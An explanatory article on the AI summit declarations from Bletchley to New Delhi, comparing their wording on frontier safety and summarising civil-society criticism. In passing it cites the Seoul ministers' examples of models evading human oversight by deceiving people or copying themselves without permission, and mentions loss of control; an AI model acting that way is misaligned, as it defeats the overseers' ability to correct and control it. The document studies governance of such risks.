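# How civil society judges the safety commitments in AI summit declarations

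## What are the AI summits, and what does a declaration bind anyone to do?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027. At or after each meeting, a group of governments has endorsed a summit declaration, a joint text that sets out their views on AI and what they intend to do about it.

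Summit declarations are not legally binding, so a government that endorses one and then ignores it breaks no treaty and faces no penalty. But officials can act on the text, the next host can repeat or omit parts of it, and outsiders can compare it with what governments later do. Research institutes and advocacy groups make that comparison, and their judgments depend a good deal on who wrote the declaration, who endorsed it, and what else the summit produced.

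### The summits in order

| Summit | Date | Host | Declaration | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU |
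| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; some counts are higher |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February 2026; 91 in total by 24 February |
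| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | None yet | None yet |

The Bletchley summit had the narrowest purpose. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the aim as finding the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The UK government's list of endorsers in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes both China and the United States.

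The Seoul summit produced three texts, all of which the Australian government reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders met by video on the first day, China Daily reported, and adopted a short declaration with an annex on cooperation in safety science. Ministers met in person on the second day and adopted a longer statement, which contains most of the detail on severe risks. By then the agenda had widened from safety to "safety, innovation and inclusivity". The Paris summit widened it further to include jobs, culture and energy, and the New Delhi summit had seven pillars, including the trustworthiness of AI systems.

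Counts of endorsers differ between sources. For Paris, the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries and two regional bodies. *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (TechCentral.ie, 2025) counted 61 countries three days after the summit closed, and *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* (HCAMag) gave 64 signatories in all. Late endorsements probably explain some of the difference, as they certainly do for New Delhi. *India AI Impact Summit* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had announced 86 countries and two international organisations as of 21 February. Three days later, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91. The official list from India's Ministry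 of External Affairs (2026) had 92 endorsers by the end of May: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

A declaration that asks little is easier to endorse, so a growing list of endorsers is not evidence of a stronger text. The endorsers also change from one summit to the next. China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but neither of the Seoul ones. The United Kingdom and the United States endorsed every text except the Paris statement. If a later declaration lacks a sentence that an earlier one contained, the same governments may have changed their minds, or different governments may have taken part.

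On 9 November 2026, between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, some governments and companies also signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes Geneva as the "fifth" summit on AI governance, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

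### How a declaration comes about

The host leads the drafting, other governments' delegations negotiate over the drafts, and each government then decides whether to endorse the result. Little of this happens in public. The European Union is a partial exception because the European Commission needs the member states' approval before it endorses anything on the EU's behalf, and that approval leaves a written record.

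The record of how the EU came to endorse the Paris statement is fairly complete. The Council of the EU set out the steps in *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). On 2 December 2024 the Council, which represents the member states, authorised the Commission to negotiate. The Commission then took drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and invited the delegations to discuss them and send written comments. The Council received a final version, revised to reflect those comments, on 4 February. The member states approved it unanimously on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, as the Council recorded in *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

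Even then the wording was not final. In the version that the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants claimed to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". A small edit removed that claim from the published statement, in which they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums.

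The New Delhi summit left less room for last-minute changes. The Council of the EU sent delegations a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which is dated 10 February, nine days before the leaders gathered. The draft uses "A", "B" and "C" as placeholders for the endorsers. Its body text matches the final declaration except for spelling, grammar and a blank for the number of countries.

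A group that publishes its criticism after a declaration is released can influence only the next one, because the negotiation is over. To change the current text, it would have to reach the host or a friendly delegation weeks earlier, probably without having seen a draft.

Governments can decline to endorse a summit declaration, and some do. When the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement, a spokesperson for the prime minister said it would sign only what was in "the UK's national interest", Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported. They also reported that, according to the French president's office, more countries might still join after the event. New Zealand took almost a year to join the Bletchley Declaration.

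The Council of the EU treated the Bletchley declaration as a "non-binding instrument" in *End of Written Procedure* (2023). It did the same for the Seoul texts in *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), for the Paris text, and for the New Delhi text in *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). None of the declarations contains a ratification clause, sets a penalty or assigns a body to check compliance. They also appear not to cover military AI. A footnote in the circulated draft of the Paris statement limits it to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

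### Why the wording matters anyway

Governments bargain over the declarations, which suggests that the texts matter to them even though they are not binding. The United Kingdom refused to sign one. Italy voted for the EU to endorse the Paris statement but filed a formal note reserving its position on one initiative in it, a platform for "public interest AI", because too few details were available. Some of this may be meant for audiences at home, but non-binding text also has practical effects.

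One use of a declaration is to set an agenda. At Bletchley, the governments wrote that their work on frontier AI risk would focus on building a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and developing risk-based policies in their own countries. They also agreed to meet again in 2024. Risks on the agenda are more likely to get attention, in meetings and papers, than those left out.

Declarations also give officials a mandate. At Seoul, ministers said they planned to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This creates no legal duty, but a civil servant who wants staff or time for the problem can show the finance ministry a statement with the minister's name and a rough date on it. Outsiders can check progress against the same date.

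Each declaration can also serve as a starting point for the next. The leaders at Seoul presented their declaration as "building on the work laid out" at Bletchley. Nearly nine months later, the Paris signatories commended both earlier summits and wrote that they "note" the voluntary commitments from them. Negotiators can defend earlier language as settled because their governments have already accepted it, but once it is dropped, someone has to argue for restoring it. The New Delhi declaration doesn't refer to any earlier summit, so someone who read only that text would not learn that the earlier commitments had existed.

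### What else comes out of a summit

At an AI summit, governments endorse a declaration. Alongside it, companies often announce their own pledges, and governments or international bodies launch institutions and reports. News reports tend to run these together, so a claim that "the summit agreed" to something can refer to quite different promises by different people.

In a statement published by the UK Parliament, a minister listed the Bletchley declaration alongside several other results. Leading AI companies had published their safety policies, with the government's encouragement. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The government had also launched the AI Safety Institute, a public body to test models and research their safety. Of these, only the declaration was endorsed by all the countries present.

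Company pledges are voluntary and commit only the companies that make them. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at Seoul in May 2024. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders "note" these commitments, which acknowledges them without taking on any part of them. New Delhi had its own set of voluntary commitments, including one on testing AI systems in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*.

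Summits also produce institutions and reports, which can continue whatever the next declaration contains. At the Seoul summit, ten countries agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, according to techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*. At the Paris summit, France and two UN agencies started a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) helps to lead. Declarations sometimes mention such bodies, but welcoming an institution does not commit the signatories to fund it or follow its advice.

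A few documents fit more than one of these categories. On the second day at Bletchley, the UK government issued a separate statement on testing, *Safety Testing* (2023), in the name of ten countries, the EU and ten companies. China had endorsed the declaration but is not among these countries. The leaders of the same ten countries endorsed the Seoul Declaration six months later. Only this smaller group, not all the countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration, agreed to what the statement says about testing.

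### The terms, and who does the assessing

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Bletchley governments described these as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also included certain narrow systems that could cause harm. Because the definition changes as models improve, a 2023 promise about frontier AI covers models that did not exist when governments made it. The models they had in mind are no longer among the most capable.

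*Frontier safety* means preventing severe harm from frontier AI models, including their misuse for weapons or cyberattacks and the loss of human control over them. The Seoul ministers gave the examples of a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group develop chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

*Trustworthiness* is broader and much looser. It covers whether a system is reliable, transparent, fair, secure and accountable. All four summits' texts use the word "trustworthy", but none defines it. The two ideas overlap, but a government can promote trustworthy AI in hiring or welfare without doing anything about biological weapons, and a text can keep the word "trustworthy" after every sentence on frontier safety has been removed. It takes close reading to tell when this has happened.

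Civil society here means organisations that are neither governments nor companies. Research institutes and think tanks, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, tend to compare summit texts and ask what policy would follow from them. Rights organisations such as Amnesty International look for protection against discrimination and surveillance, trade unions look at what happens to workers, and campaign groups such as PauseAI look for limits on the development of the most powerful models. These priorities can conflict, so a text that pleases one group may disappoint another. Civil-society representatives took part in the Paris summit, and the Swiss government has promised consultations open to them before Geneva, but the lists of endorsers contain only governments and intergovernmental bodies.

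## How can one tell whether a text has kept or dropped a safety commitment?

To judge whether governments kept a promise, readers first have to work out which sentences in a summit declaration are promises. This is hard because governments use most of the sentences to say what they think ("we recognize", "we welcome") and only a few to say what they will do. Words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" appear in both kinds.

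The most detailed public rules for telling commitments from other statements come from the study of G7 summits. Since 1996, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked whether G7 leaders carried out what they promised at their annual meetings. The group's rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). To count as a commitment, a statement must be discrete, precise, politically binding and about what "we", the members, will do in the future. Calling an issue "a critical concern" sets a direction and doesn't count. Calling on others to act doesn't count either, unless the members control them.

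### From sentence to finding

Adapted to AI summit declarations, the method has five steps.

1. Split the text into sentences, and split again any sentence that joins two different actions with "and".
2. Ask of each one who acts, what they will do, on what, and by when. A sentence without an actor or an action can name a risk, but it can't be a commitment.
3. Rank the verb. "Commit", "resolve" and "will" are the strongest. "Intend", "plan" and "aim" come next, because they leave room to fall short. "Recognise", "note", "welcome" and "commend" promise nothing.
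4. Find the predecessor: the latest earlier sentence on the same subject, even if it is two summits old.
5. Record the finding. The commitment is kept if the new sentence has at least the same force, weakened if it has less, and dropped if there is no such sentence.

Ranking the verbs takes judgement. The Global Governance Program's manual counts "intend to" as a commitment and excludes "note", "welcome" and "recognize the importance". But another list in the manual, added in 2020, puts "recognize" on its own among the weakly binding verbs and "affirm" among the strongly binding ones. By that list, a government that affirms the urgency of a problem has made a strong commitment without promising to do anything. Readers therefore have to consider the verb together with its object, because affirming something is a commitment only if the thing affirmed is an intention to act.

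The result also depends on which earlier text one compares against. Someone who compares the New Delhi declaration only with the Paris statement will find little change on frontier safety, because most of the relevant sentences were already missing from the Paris statement. Comparing each text with the last one that contained the commitment shows when the commitment was dropped.

### The four summits' texts side by side

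The table's wording comes from the copies published by the UK government (Bletchley), the Australian government (Seoul) and the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (Paris), and from the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). For Seoul, each cell uses the strongest relevant sentence from either the leaders' or the ministers' text. The first two rows track whether governments named a risk, which is less than promising to act on it.

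| Subject | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or catastrophic risk named | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Kept: "severe risks", with chemical and biological weapons as an example | Dropped | Still absent |
| Loss of control named | Yes: "issues of control" | Kept, in more detail: models that "evade human oversight" | Dropped | Still absent |
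| Testing by state institutes | Testing tools and public-sector capability on the agenda; no institutes | Strengthened: ministers "plan" to share evaluation datasets and work on testing guidelines through institutes | Dropped | Still absent |
| Risk thresholds | None | New: ministers "plan" to identify them and hope for proposals before Paris | Dropped | Still absent |
| Shared scientific assessment | "Resolve" to support a research network on frontier AI safety | Kept: "resolve" to advance future reports on AI risk | Weakened: "reaffirmed" commitment to a scientific panel on AI in general | Dropped |
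| Company accountability | "Affirm" that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" | Kept: "reaffirming the particular responsibility of developers" | Weakened: "note the voluntary commitments" | Weakened again: "recognize the importance" of "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Trustworthiness | "Resolve" to work together to ensure it | Weakened: "intend" to work together to promote the use of trustworthy AI | Weakened again: a shared priority, with no action that binds all signatories | Weakened again: "foundational to building trust", with no actor |

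Most of the lost subjects disappeared between Seoul and Paris. Four of the seven were already gone when India drafted its declaration, which left only shared scientific assessment to drop.

That row is also the hardest to code. In the Paris statement, participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly had outlined in its Global Digital Compact. The verb is strong, but the panel is a different body from the group behind the International AI Safety Report, and the signatories did not connect it to frontier risk. A coder who cares mainly about whether governments support joint science could reasonably record "kept", though "weakened" fits better if the commitment being coded is to frontier safety.

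The row on loss of control matters most for China. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, a 2024 compilation of joint statements, includes Bletchley's lines on misuse and control in its account of the threats that both countries have acknowledged. Since China endorsed neither Seoul text, the Bletchley declaration is the only one from the four summits in which it named loss of control as a risk.

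### The Seoul plan for risk thresholds

At Seoul, the ministers of 27 countries and the EU wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the model capabilities that could pose such risks. The sentence has an actor, an action and an object. It also has a date, because the ministers wanted proposals before the Paris summit, about nine months later.

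The date, though, is attached to the weakest part of the sentence. The ministers wrote of "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", so a government could spend nine months on drafts that led to nothing and still claim to have kept the commitment. The commitment ranks in the middle because outsiders could check whether proposals existed by February 2025, but could not hold anyone to a finished set of thresholds.

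Other accounts made the ministers' agreement in Seoul sound firmer than it was. In a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, UK Government officials announced that 27 nations "commit to work together" and were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly called the thresholds red lines in the title of its article, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. A red line would prohibit something outright, whereas the ministers were discussing the point at which a model would need safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a scholarly proposal, treats agreement on how to respond to each threshold as part of what states settled in Seoul, but the ministers had only recognised "the need" for proactive measures. Anyone who uses accounts like these as the baseline will overestimate how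 much the commitments weakened at Paris.

The Paris statement does not mention thresholds, severe risks or dangerous capabilities, even to report that work on them was continuing, so it counts as having dropped the safety commitment.

A change of endorsers could only partly explain this. Six of the 27 countries behind the ministers' plan did not endorse the Paris statement: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other 21 did, as did the EU, so they endorsed the plan in May 2024 and a text without it the following February. China had never endorsed the plan, so it could not have dropped it.

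A later declaration may leave out a commitment because it has already been fulfilled. For example, the Seoul ministers looked forward to the final version of the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, which came out in time for the Paris summit, so nobody needed to ask for it again. Nothing in the Paris statement suggests that the thresholds were also finished. Governments may have exchanged proposals in private, but that concerns whether they carried out the commitment, which the statement's wording can't show.

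### Does "note" keep a commitment or weaken it?

The Paris signatories ended their one sentence on the earlier summits with the words "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". On a generous reading, this keeps all the earlier commitments, because they named both summits, praised them and pointed to what came out of them, and so had no need to repeat it.

The generous reading has some merit for the company pledges. The leaders at Seoul also only "noted" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so the verb did not change in Paris. But in the same sentence, the Seoul leaders recognised "the particular responsibility of organizations developing and deploying frontier AI". The Paris signatories left that out and acknowledged only that some companies had made pledges.

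It works less well for the governments' own undertakings. The phrase "voluntary commitments" may not cover them. If it does, the signatories were noting their own promises as though somebody else had made them. At Bletchley, governments had resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks. A government can note that resolution without saying that it still intends to act on it.

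The drafters used stronger verbs nearby. One paragraph earlier, participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to the scientific panel. In the sentence right after the one on frontier safety, the signatories wrote that they "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue work on transparency. The paragraph on trust and safety therefore contains a promise, but it concerns matters such as disinformation, and frontier safety is only mentioned. The frontier safety sentence was already in the version that the Council of the EU circulated three days before the summit, so its wording was not a last-minute slip.

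The company pledges are best classed as "weakened". The governments' specific promises on thresholds and testing are best classed as "dropped", because a general reference that uses the verb "note" does not carry them forward.

### From "especially urgent" to "remains important"

One sentence in the New Delhi declaration resembles the frontier safety language of 2023. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The opening words are so similar that someone probably adapted the Bletchley sentence, though no public drafting record confirms it.

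Four things changed:

- "Affirm" became "noting", in a clause that only introduces the main point.
- "These potential risks" became "the potential security aspects".
- The reference to "actions to address them" disappeared.
- "Especially urgent" became "remains important".

The second change matters most. At Bletchley, "these" referred to an earlier sentence about serious or catastrophic harm, but "security aspects" refers to nothing earlier in the New Delhi declaration, which never uses the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The phrase might mean the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or the protection of AI systems from hackers. A defender could say that it covers both, and loss of control as well, but nothing in the text would settle whether that is right.

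Bletchley's governments stated a priority and New Delhi's stated a weaker one, so the finding is "weakened", though neither sentence is a commitment. New Delhi's text has no equivalent of the promises that accompanied Bletchley's priority, including one to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The closest match in wording is the International Network of AI for Science Institutions, but its purpose is to speed up the use of AI in scientific research.

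At least 26 of the 28 countries that first endorsed the Bletchley declaration also endorsed this one, including the United Kingdom, the United States and China.

### Where readers go wrong

Counting words is the quickest way to compare texts, but it can mislead badly. "Trustworthy" appears twice in the Bletchley Declaration and three times in the Paris statement, so a word count would make Paris the stronger text on trustworthiness. Yet in one of Bletchley's two uses, governments "resolve to work together" to ensure trustworthy AI. In Paris, one use describes an approach, one is in a list of priorities, and one describes the aim of a platform launched by a few founding members. The Paris statement also uses "safety" four times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit.

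A declaration can keep a term without attaching any duty to it, as the New Delhi declaration does. In its section called "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers "recognize the development" of the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. They do not promise to use it, fund it or meet any standard in it. Business Standard, in *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, reported that the declaration "calls for the development" of the Commons, but the endorsers only recognized that development and did not call for it.

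References to earlier documents also need care, because some carry a promise forward. In 2009 the G20 leaders promised to phase out fossil-fuel subsidies over the medium term. They later reaffirmed that promise, and the Global Governance Program's manual treats the new commitment as inheriting the original timetable. The manual also assumes that promises leaders don't renew would normally expire or dwindle. This assumption about how governments behave may not hold for every AI commitment, but it explains why an assessor would treat "reaffirm" and "note" so differently.

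Some of the firmest duties appear outside the declarations. At Bletchley, the most specific language on government testing was in a separate statement on safety testing. Its participants wrote that tests of frontier models "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", and governments planned to invest in the public capacity to run them. Someone who attributes this language to the Bletchley Declaration will wrongly conclude that China, India and Brazil later abandoned a position they had never taken.

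The strictest promise from Seoul came from companies, and governments only noted it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The same paper reports that eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed had not published the safety framework they had promised.

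An assessor who searches for the word "evaluation" might mistake New Delhi's voluntary pledge on under-represented languages for a continuation of safety testing. It is safest to code each side document separately, with its own list of signatories, and to record a duty as dropped from the declaration only if the declaration once contained it.

### What others have measured

No published study appears to have coded the four summits' declarations sentence by sentence. The closest is *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a mixed-methods analysis of 13 AI governance documents published between January 2018 and August 2025. Eight came from EU bodies, two from the OECD and the G20, and three from UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. The researchers selected formal policies, guidelines and regulations but no summit declarations, so their results can't show whether summit language changed.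 They published their corpus openly, so others could add the summit texts to it.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how to verify claims about AI safety, uses a quicker method and compares names. The summits went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi, and the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The paper argues that these changes, though each had its own cause, all lead away from checking for catastrophic risk before a model's release. The names suggest the same trend as the table, but the comparison leaves out Seoul, where ministers wrote the most detailed commitments of the series, and it can't show which commitment was dropped.

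No one has independently tested the codings in the table. Two people would have to code the texts separately and compare their results to find out how often careful readers disagree. The row on scientific assessment suggests that they sometimes would disagree.

### Scoring delivery instead of wording

The G7 Research Group instead checks whether each government did what it promised. Its analysts pick a set of priority commitments from a summit and usually follow them until the next summit. For each commitment, a government scores +1 for full or nearly full compliance and −1 for complete or nearly complete failure. It scores 0 if the work is under way but unfinished, or if something outside the executive's control has blocked it.

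The group then averages the scores. In a worked example in the Global Governance Program's manual, seven members score +1, one scores 0 and one scores −1, so the average is (7 − 1) ÷ 9, or +0.67. To turn this into a percentage, analysts add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100, which gives 83.5%. If every member has started work and none has finished, the average is 0 and the published figure is 50%, which a casual reader could take to mean that governments kept half their promises.

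Using this method on the Seoul thresholds plan would mean checking what each of the 27 governments and the EU did between May 2024 and February 2025. A government that helped to write proposals might score +1 even though the Paris statement dropped the subject. Governments could also repeat a promise word for word at three summits and score −1 each time.

The manual does contain one measure based on wording, a test of ambition that the political scientist John Kirton added in March 2026. It sorts commitments by whether members promise to do more than before ("implement", "build") or no more than before ("continue", "reaffirm"). Of the 21 commitments the group assessed from the 1996 summit, the more ambitious ones averaged 78% compliance and the rest 60%.

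The manual's figures for 2025, 78% and 35%, are much further apart mainly because Kirton's formula halves the score of every low-ambition commitment. Before halving, the 35% was about 70%, so the real gap was about eight points, across only 20 commitments. That is thin evidence that firmer wording goes with better compliance, and it doesn't show that one causes the other.

Neither version of the score would reflect what happened at Paris, because the G7 Research Group scores only commitments, and a sentence in which governments "note" something is not one. A promise that becomes a note is no longer counted, so a summit series could improve its compliance score while its governments promised less and less.

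## Why were the 2023 and 2024 texts criticised when they did address frontier risk?

The Bletchley and Seoul texts have the strongest language on frontier safety of any declaration from the four summits. Civil-society groups still criticised Bletchley, some of them harshly. Many critics thought a summit on AI safety should have spent more time on systems already in use in hiring, welfare and policing. Others welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but objected that governments had bound neither themselves nor the companies.

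### The open letter of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, names the three British organisations that coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 48 member unions have about 5.5 million members; and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group.

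According to the TUC, the letter's signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and some members of the House of Lords. Union federations accounted for most of the people the signatories represented. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* puts the International Trade Union Confederation alone at 191 million members, though probably few of them had a view on the Bletchley agenda.

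The signatories thought the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about existential risk when people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision or facing biometric surveillance. They also thought companies building frontier systems had too much influence over the rules, and affected workers and communities had too little. They asked for those communities to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed.

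The letter's signatories criticised the summit's scope and guest list. They could not have been judging the Bletchley declaration, because governments had not yet published it. They proposed no law, no risk threshold and no wording for the declaration. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones, and did not ask Sunak to ignore future risks.

### Critics inside the room

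The Ada Lovelace Institute had already made a more detailed case for a wider scope in *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023). Davies and Birtwistle sorted AI harms into four groups: accidents, deliberate misuse, supply-chain harms such as poor labour conditions, and structural harms such as market concentration. They thought a global safety regime could reasonably cover all four. They also doubted that "frontier" was a usable target for regulation, because there was no agreed test for which models qualified and some people in the industry claimed that no model then in use did.

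On the first day of the 2023 summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute and eleven other attendees signed a joint statement, the *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then pass new ones requiring independent testing throughout a system's development and use, with sanctions for companies that failed to comply. The signatories calling for regulation of "the full range of risks" included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so the call did not come only from people who doubted those risks.

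Another signatory, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, had chaired the summit's roundtable on risks to society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs’ summaries* (2023) calls some of these risks "an existential threat to democracy" in its account of her session. The summit therefore discussed wider harms, even if they were not its main subject.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about corporate power. On the second day its director, Amba Kak, told ministers and company executives that ever-larger models require chips, cloud computing and data that only a few firms control. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, Kak (2023) also welcomed the move towards independent testing in the companies' new promise to let governments test models before release, but said the agreement would be "fragile" until lawmakers wrote it into national law.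 She asked what would happen to the systems already on the market.

In Amnesty International's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, two of its staff criticised the declaration's wording. They welcomed the reference to protecting human rights but suspected "lip service", because governments had not mentioned their existing duties under international human rights law. Frontier-safety assessors make much the same complaint when a text names a catastrophic risk but promises nothing about it.

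### The groups that welcomed Bletchley

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, called the text "an important step forward" in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*. He was heartened that countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China had agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. But he found that the safety policies leading companies had just published lacked key details, and he wanted outsiders to oversee them. He hoped the Seoul summit would agree on international standards and monitoring. He warned that work on frontier risks must not detract from work on harms that vulnerable people already faced.

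The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on catastrophic risks from technology, wanted firmer measures from the start. Before Bletchley, its *FLI AI Summit Recommendations* (2023) offered governments a complete draft declaration and urged them to use "hard law where appropriate". Just before Seoul, its *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit* (2024) credited governments with "meaningful steps forward" since Bletchley, but asked for measures that were still missing: binding guardrails compatible across countries, credible external evaluations of advanced models, and risk thresholds that governments would develop together.

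In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), published the same day, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called more bluntly for strict government regulation instead of voluntary codes. He complained that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI companies.

Some people welcomed the Bletchley summit for reasons other than its declaration. The commentary *On the UK Summit* counts the event as a success mainly because it produced promises of two further summits and put pressure on AI companies to publish safety policies. Someone could hold that view and still think the declaration was weak.

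### Two standards of safety

These verdicts rest on two different standards. Nobody set them out as formal arguments, but the premises are not hard to reconstruct. The case for judging a declaration by what it does about severe harm from frontier AI goes roughly like this:

1. The most capable models may soon help someone to carry out a biological or cyber attack, or may escape the control of the people running them.
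2. The harm could be enormous and could cross borders, so one government can't prevent it alone.
3. Other bodies already deal with bias, misinformation and job losses.
4. So when governments meet to discuss AI safety, what matters most is what they promise about the most capable models.

The case for judging it by how well it protects people from systems already in use has different premises:

1. AI systems are harming people now, and there is about a decade of evidence for it.
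2. The harm depends on where and on whom an organisation uses a system, at least as much as on how capable the system is.
3. Governments already have laws and regulators that could deal with much of it.
4. Making those work is also good preparation for more capable systems.
5. So what matters most is whether the text protects the people affected, and whether they had a say in it.

The weakest premise in the first argument, and one the British government relied on, is probably that other bodies were dealing with the other harms. Its *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) defines AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harm to individuals, which is about as broad a definition as the critics could have wanted. It then confines the summit mainly to misuse and loss of control. The government said it did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation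 or mass automation, but thought they were best addressed through existing international processes and each country's own policies.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee tested this claim a week after the summit, in a hearing transcribed in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, agreed that bias was a safety risk. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked where the instructions to British regulators were, given that the American government was already preparing its own. Emran Mian, a senior official, replied that regulators had the powers they needed. Clark pointed out that the government's standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports in over a year.

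The international half of the claim was also open to doubt. The government had cited, among other processes, the Council of Europe's negotiations on a binding treaty on AI and human rights. Amnesty International accused the United Kingdom and the United States of trying to exclude the private sector from that treaty. If that was right, the British government was referring critics to the negotiations while working to narrow the treaty's scope. But a non-binding declaration from Bletchley would not have closed these gaps, so they are a stronger criticism of British policy than of the summit's choice of subject.

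The second argument also has a weakness. It is plausible that context matters more than capability when a welfare office uses a scoring system, but less plausible for biological weapons, where a few people with access to one very capable model might do the damage from anywhere. Enforcing discrimination law would not teach a regulator how to test for that risk. Clifford told the committee that even the companies didn't know enough about extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, which was why he wanted national security agencies involved.

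### Do the two standards conflict?

Addressing frontier risk and addressing present harms mostly don't conflict when it comes to testing and regulation. FLI and the signatories of the communique all wanted independent testing and binding rules. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Tech Monitor that testing before release could address hypothetical risks while protecting people "in the here-and-now". Clifford described an example from Bletchley, where the new AI Safety Institute demonstrated a model giving less ambitious advice when the prompt suggested that the user was working class.

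The overlap is limited because a laboratory test may find that bias but won't show how an employer or a benefits office will use the model. The communique's signatories therefore wanted people to examine systems in the settings where organisations use them.

The Bletchley declaration already mentions human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and a firmer sentence on each would have taken only a few lines. Invitations, ministers' time and money were scarcer than space in the text. Mian told the committee that the government had set aside £100 million for its AI safety institute over two financial years.

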